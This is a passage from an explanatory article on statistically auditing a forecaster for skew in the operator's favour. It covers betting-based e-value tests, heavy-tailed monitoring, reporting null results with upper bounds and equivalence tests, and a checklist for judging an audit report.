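She can also split her dollar equally among bets on skews of 1, 2, 4 and 8 basis points and add up the results. To guarantee an accusation, one of the four bets then has to grow 80-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes at most about 46% longer than if she had put the whole dollar on the best one.

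A more flexible option is to adjust the bet as the misses come in. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that such a bet can reach the best long-run growth rate without knowing the skew in advance, but the growth lost while learning matters in a short audit. For one of the methods they discuss, learning can lower the logarithm of the auditor's wealth by up to 3.6 over 319 days, more than the 3.0 the auditor needs for an accusation.

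Statisticians have applied this approach to banks' risk forecasts. Banks must estimate how much they might lose on their worst days and hold capital to cover it, so a forecast that is too low can save them money. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) derives approximate minimum sample sizes for detecting such underestimates with e-values and compares them with simulations. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) reports simulations in which bets of this kind detected under-reported losses even when the bank disclosed only one of two related risk measures.

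### Monitoring with heavy tails

The bet above is fair only if the errors are close to normal. If they follow a Student's t distribution, the average of the multiplier is infinite. Suppose the market crashes, the auditor's factor removal fails, and the average miss that day is 500 basis points in the operator's favor. That one day would multiply the auditor's money by about 23 and lead to an accusation on its own.

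Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, solve this by adapting the estimator that shrinks large misses gradually. In the form given in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025), the daily multiplier is

exp(φ(λ*x*) − λ²*v* / 2)

where λ is the size of the bet, *v* is an upper limit on the variance of *x*, and φ shrinks large values as Catoni's estimator does, so that φ(*y*) is log(1 + *y* + *y*²/2) when *y* is positive. The exponential of φ(*y*) is never more than 1 + *y* + *y*²/2. For an honest operator, that expression averages at most 1 + λ²*v*/2, which is less than exp(λ²*v*/2). The multiplier therefore averages at most 1, however heavy the tails are. With this bet, the 500 basis point day multiplies her money by about 9.

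On ordinary days the two bets are almost identical, so the expected time is still close to 6.0 × *s*² / *b*² if she knows the variance. If she sets her limit on the standard deviation 25% too high, the audit takes 56% longer. She can change the limit each morning as volatility changes, if she uses only past information. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) gives a version that replaces the limit on variance with a weaker one, which could help with very heavy-tailed measures such as squared errors.

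All these bets require an honest operator's next error to average zero, given everything the auditor has already seen. Overlapping forecasts violate this requirement because the auditor already knows part of the next error. The simplest fix is to bet only on forecasts that don't overlap.

### Reporting a null result

Suppose the auditor stops the 500-stock audit after 213 days, as planned in advance. Her estimate of the skew is 1 basis point with a standard error of 1.5, so the test doesn't flag the operator. It would be wrong to report that she found no bias. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

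1 + 1.645 × 1.5 = 3.5 basis points

A customer who followed forecasts with a skew of 3.5 would lose about 0.8% of her wealth a year, according to the earlier loss formula. The auditor should report that the data rule out skews above 3.5 but not the target of 3.

Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, argues that finance researchers often miss this distinction. He calls a null result "bounded" if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter, and "vacuous" if it doesn't. The two look the same in a results table that marks only statistical significance. Tan cites Fitzgerald's audit of 135 economics papers that claimed null results, in which roughly one to two thirds couldn't rule out economically significant effects. For sixteen years, he says, he read the insignificant results in his own doctoral thesis as evidence of no effect.

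A result can also rule out a skew in only one direction. The auditor's two-sided 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 3.9 basis points, so it excludes a 3-basis-point skew against the operator but not one in the operator's favor, which is the kind she is testing for.

To claim that any skew is too small to matter, she needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the skew is at least as large as the target and checks whether the data contradict that. For a skew in the operator's favor, she checks whether the upper bound is below 3. An audit with an 80% chance of detecting a skew of 3 also has an 80% chance of ruling it out if there is no skew, so the same 329 days are enough for both. If the true skew is 1, the chance of ruling out 3 is only about 50%.

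The ordinary test and the equivalence test together allow four kinds of conclusion:

| Estimate | Standard error | Flagged | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | No | 3.5 | Inconclusive, because a skew of 3 is still possible |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | No | 2.2 | Any skew in the operator's favor is below 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | Yes | 2.2 | There is a skew, but it is below 3 |
| 4.0 | 1.2 | Yes | 6.0 | There is a skew, and it may be above or below 3 |

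She must set the target before seeing the data, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) stresses in a review of statistical practice. Otherwise she could see the upper bound of 3.5, decide that only skews above 4 matter, and report that the operator passed.

Reporting the bound doesn't require a target. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest bound its data support, using the same kind of formula as the 3.5 above. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does something similar and explains that a bound taken from the data shows which effects the study rules out, not that the remaining ones are negligible. It treats one of its null results as inconclusive because the bound was too wide.

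The report should also give the minimum detectable skew, because the upper bound depends partly on luck. This audit's standard error gives it 80% power only for skews of 3.7 or more, but an estimate of −3 would have put the upper bound at −0.5, which seems to exclude any skew at all. Readers should be wary of such a strong conclusion. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of bias in peer review, is a good model because it reports both the smallest disparity it could reliably detect and upper bounds on the disparities that remain possible, and it calls its results on gender inconclusive.

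An auditor who checks the results continuously also needs a bound that holds whenever she stops. A confidence sequence provides one, but the interval is wider. After 319 days, a standard version that Wang and Ramdas give for light-tailed data extends 4.5 basis points either side of the estimate, compared with 2.4 for an ordinary 95% interval. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) construct such intervals for the average difference in accuracy between two forecasters, even when the difference changes over time.

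### Judging someone else's audit

A reader who has only the final report can check the following points:

1. The report gives the target skew in basis points per forecast, explains the choice and shows that the auditor made it before seeing the errors.
2. The forecasts come from a complete log that the operator could not edit.
3. The auditor had the operator's actual positions at the time of each forecast. If she guessed them, the report says how often the guesses were likely to be right.
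4. The sample size counts independent observations. A report that cites "a million forecasts" may describe 1,000 users who saw the same few stocks.
5. The power comes from a simulation of the test the auditor actually ran, with realistic correlations and a known skew added. The report also gives the false accusation rate when there was no skew.
6. The report lists every condition the auditor tested, including those that showed nothing.
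7. The auditor fixed the end date in advance or used a method that allows repeated looks.
8. The report states the limit she assumed on volatility and tests for skew in extreme forecasts as well as ordinary ones.
9. A comparison with a benchmark explains who supplies the benchmark and what that supplier stands to gain.
10. A clean result comes with an upper bound. If the bound is above the target, the audit has not cleared the operator.
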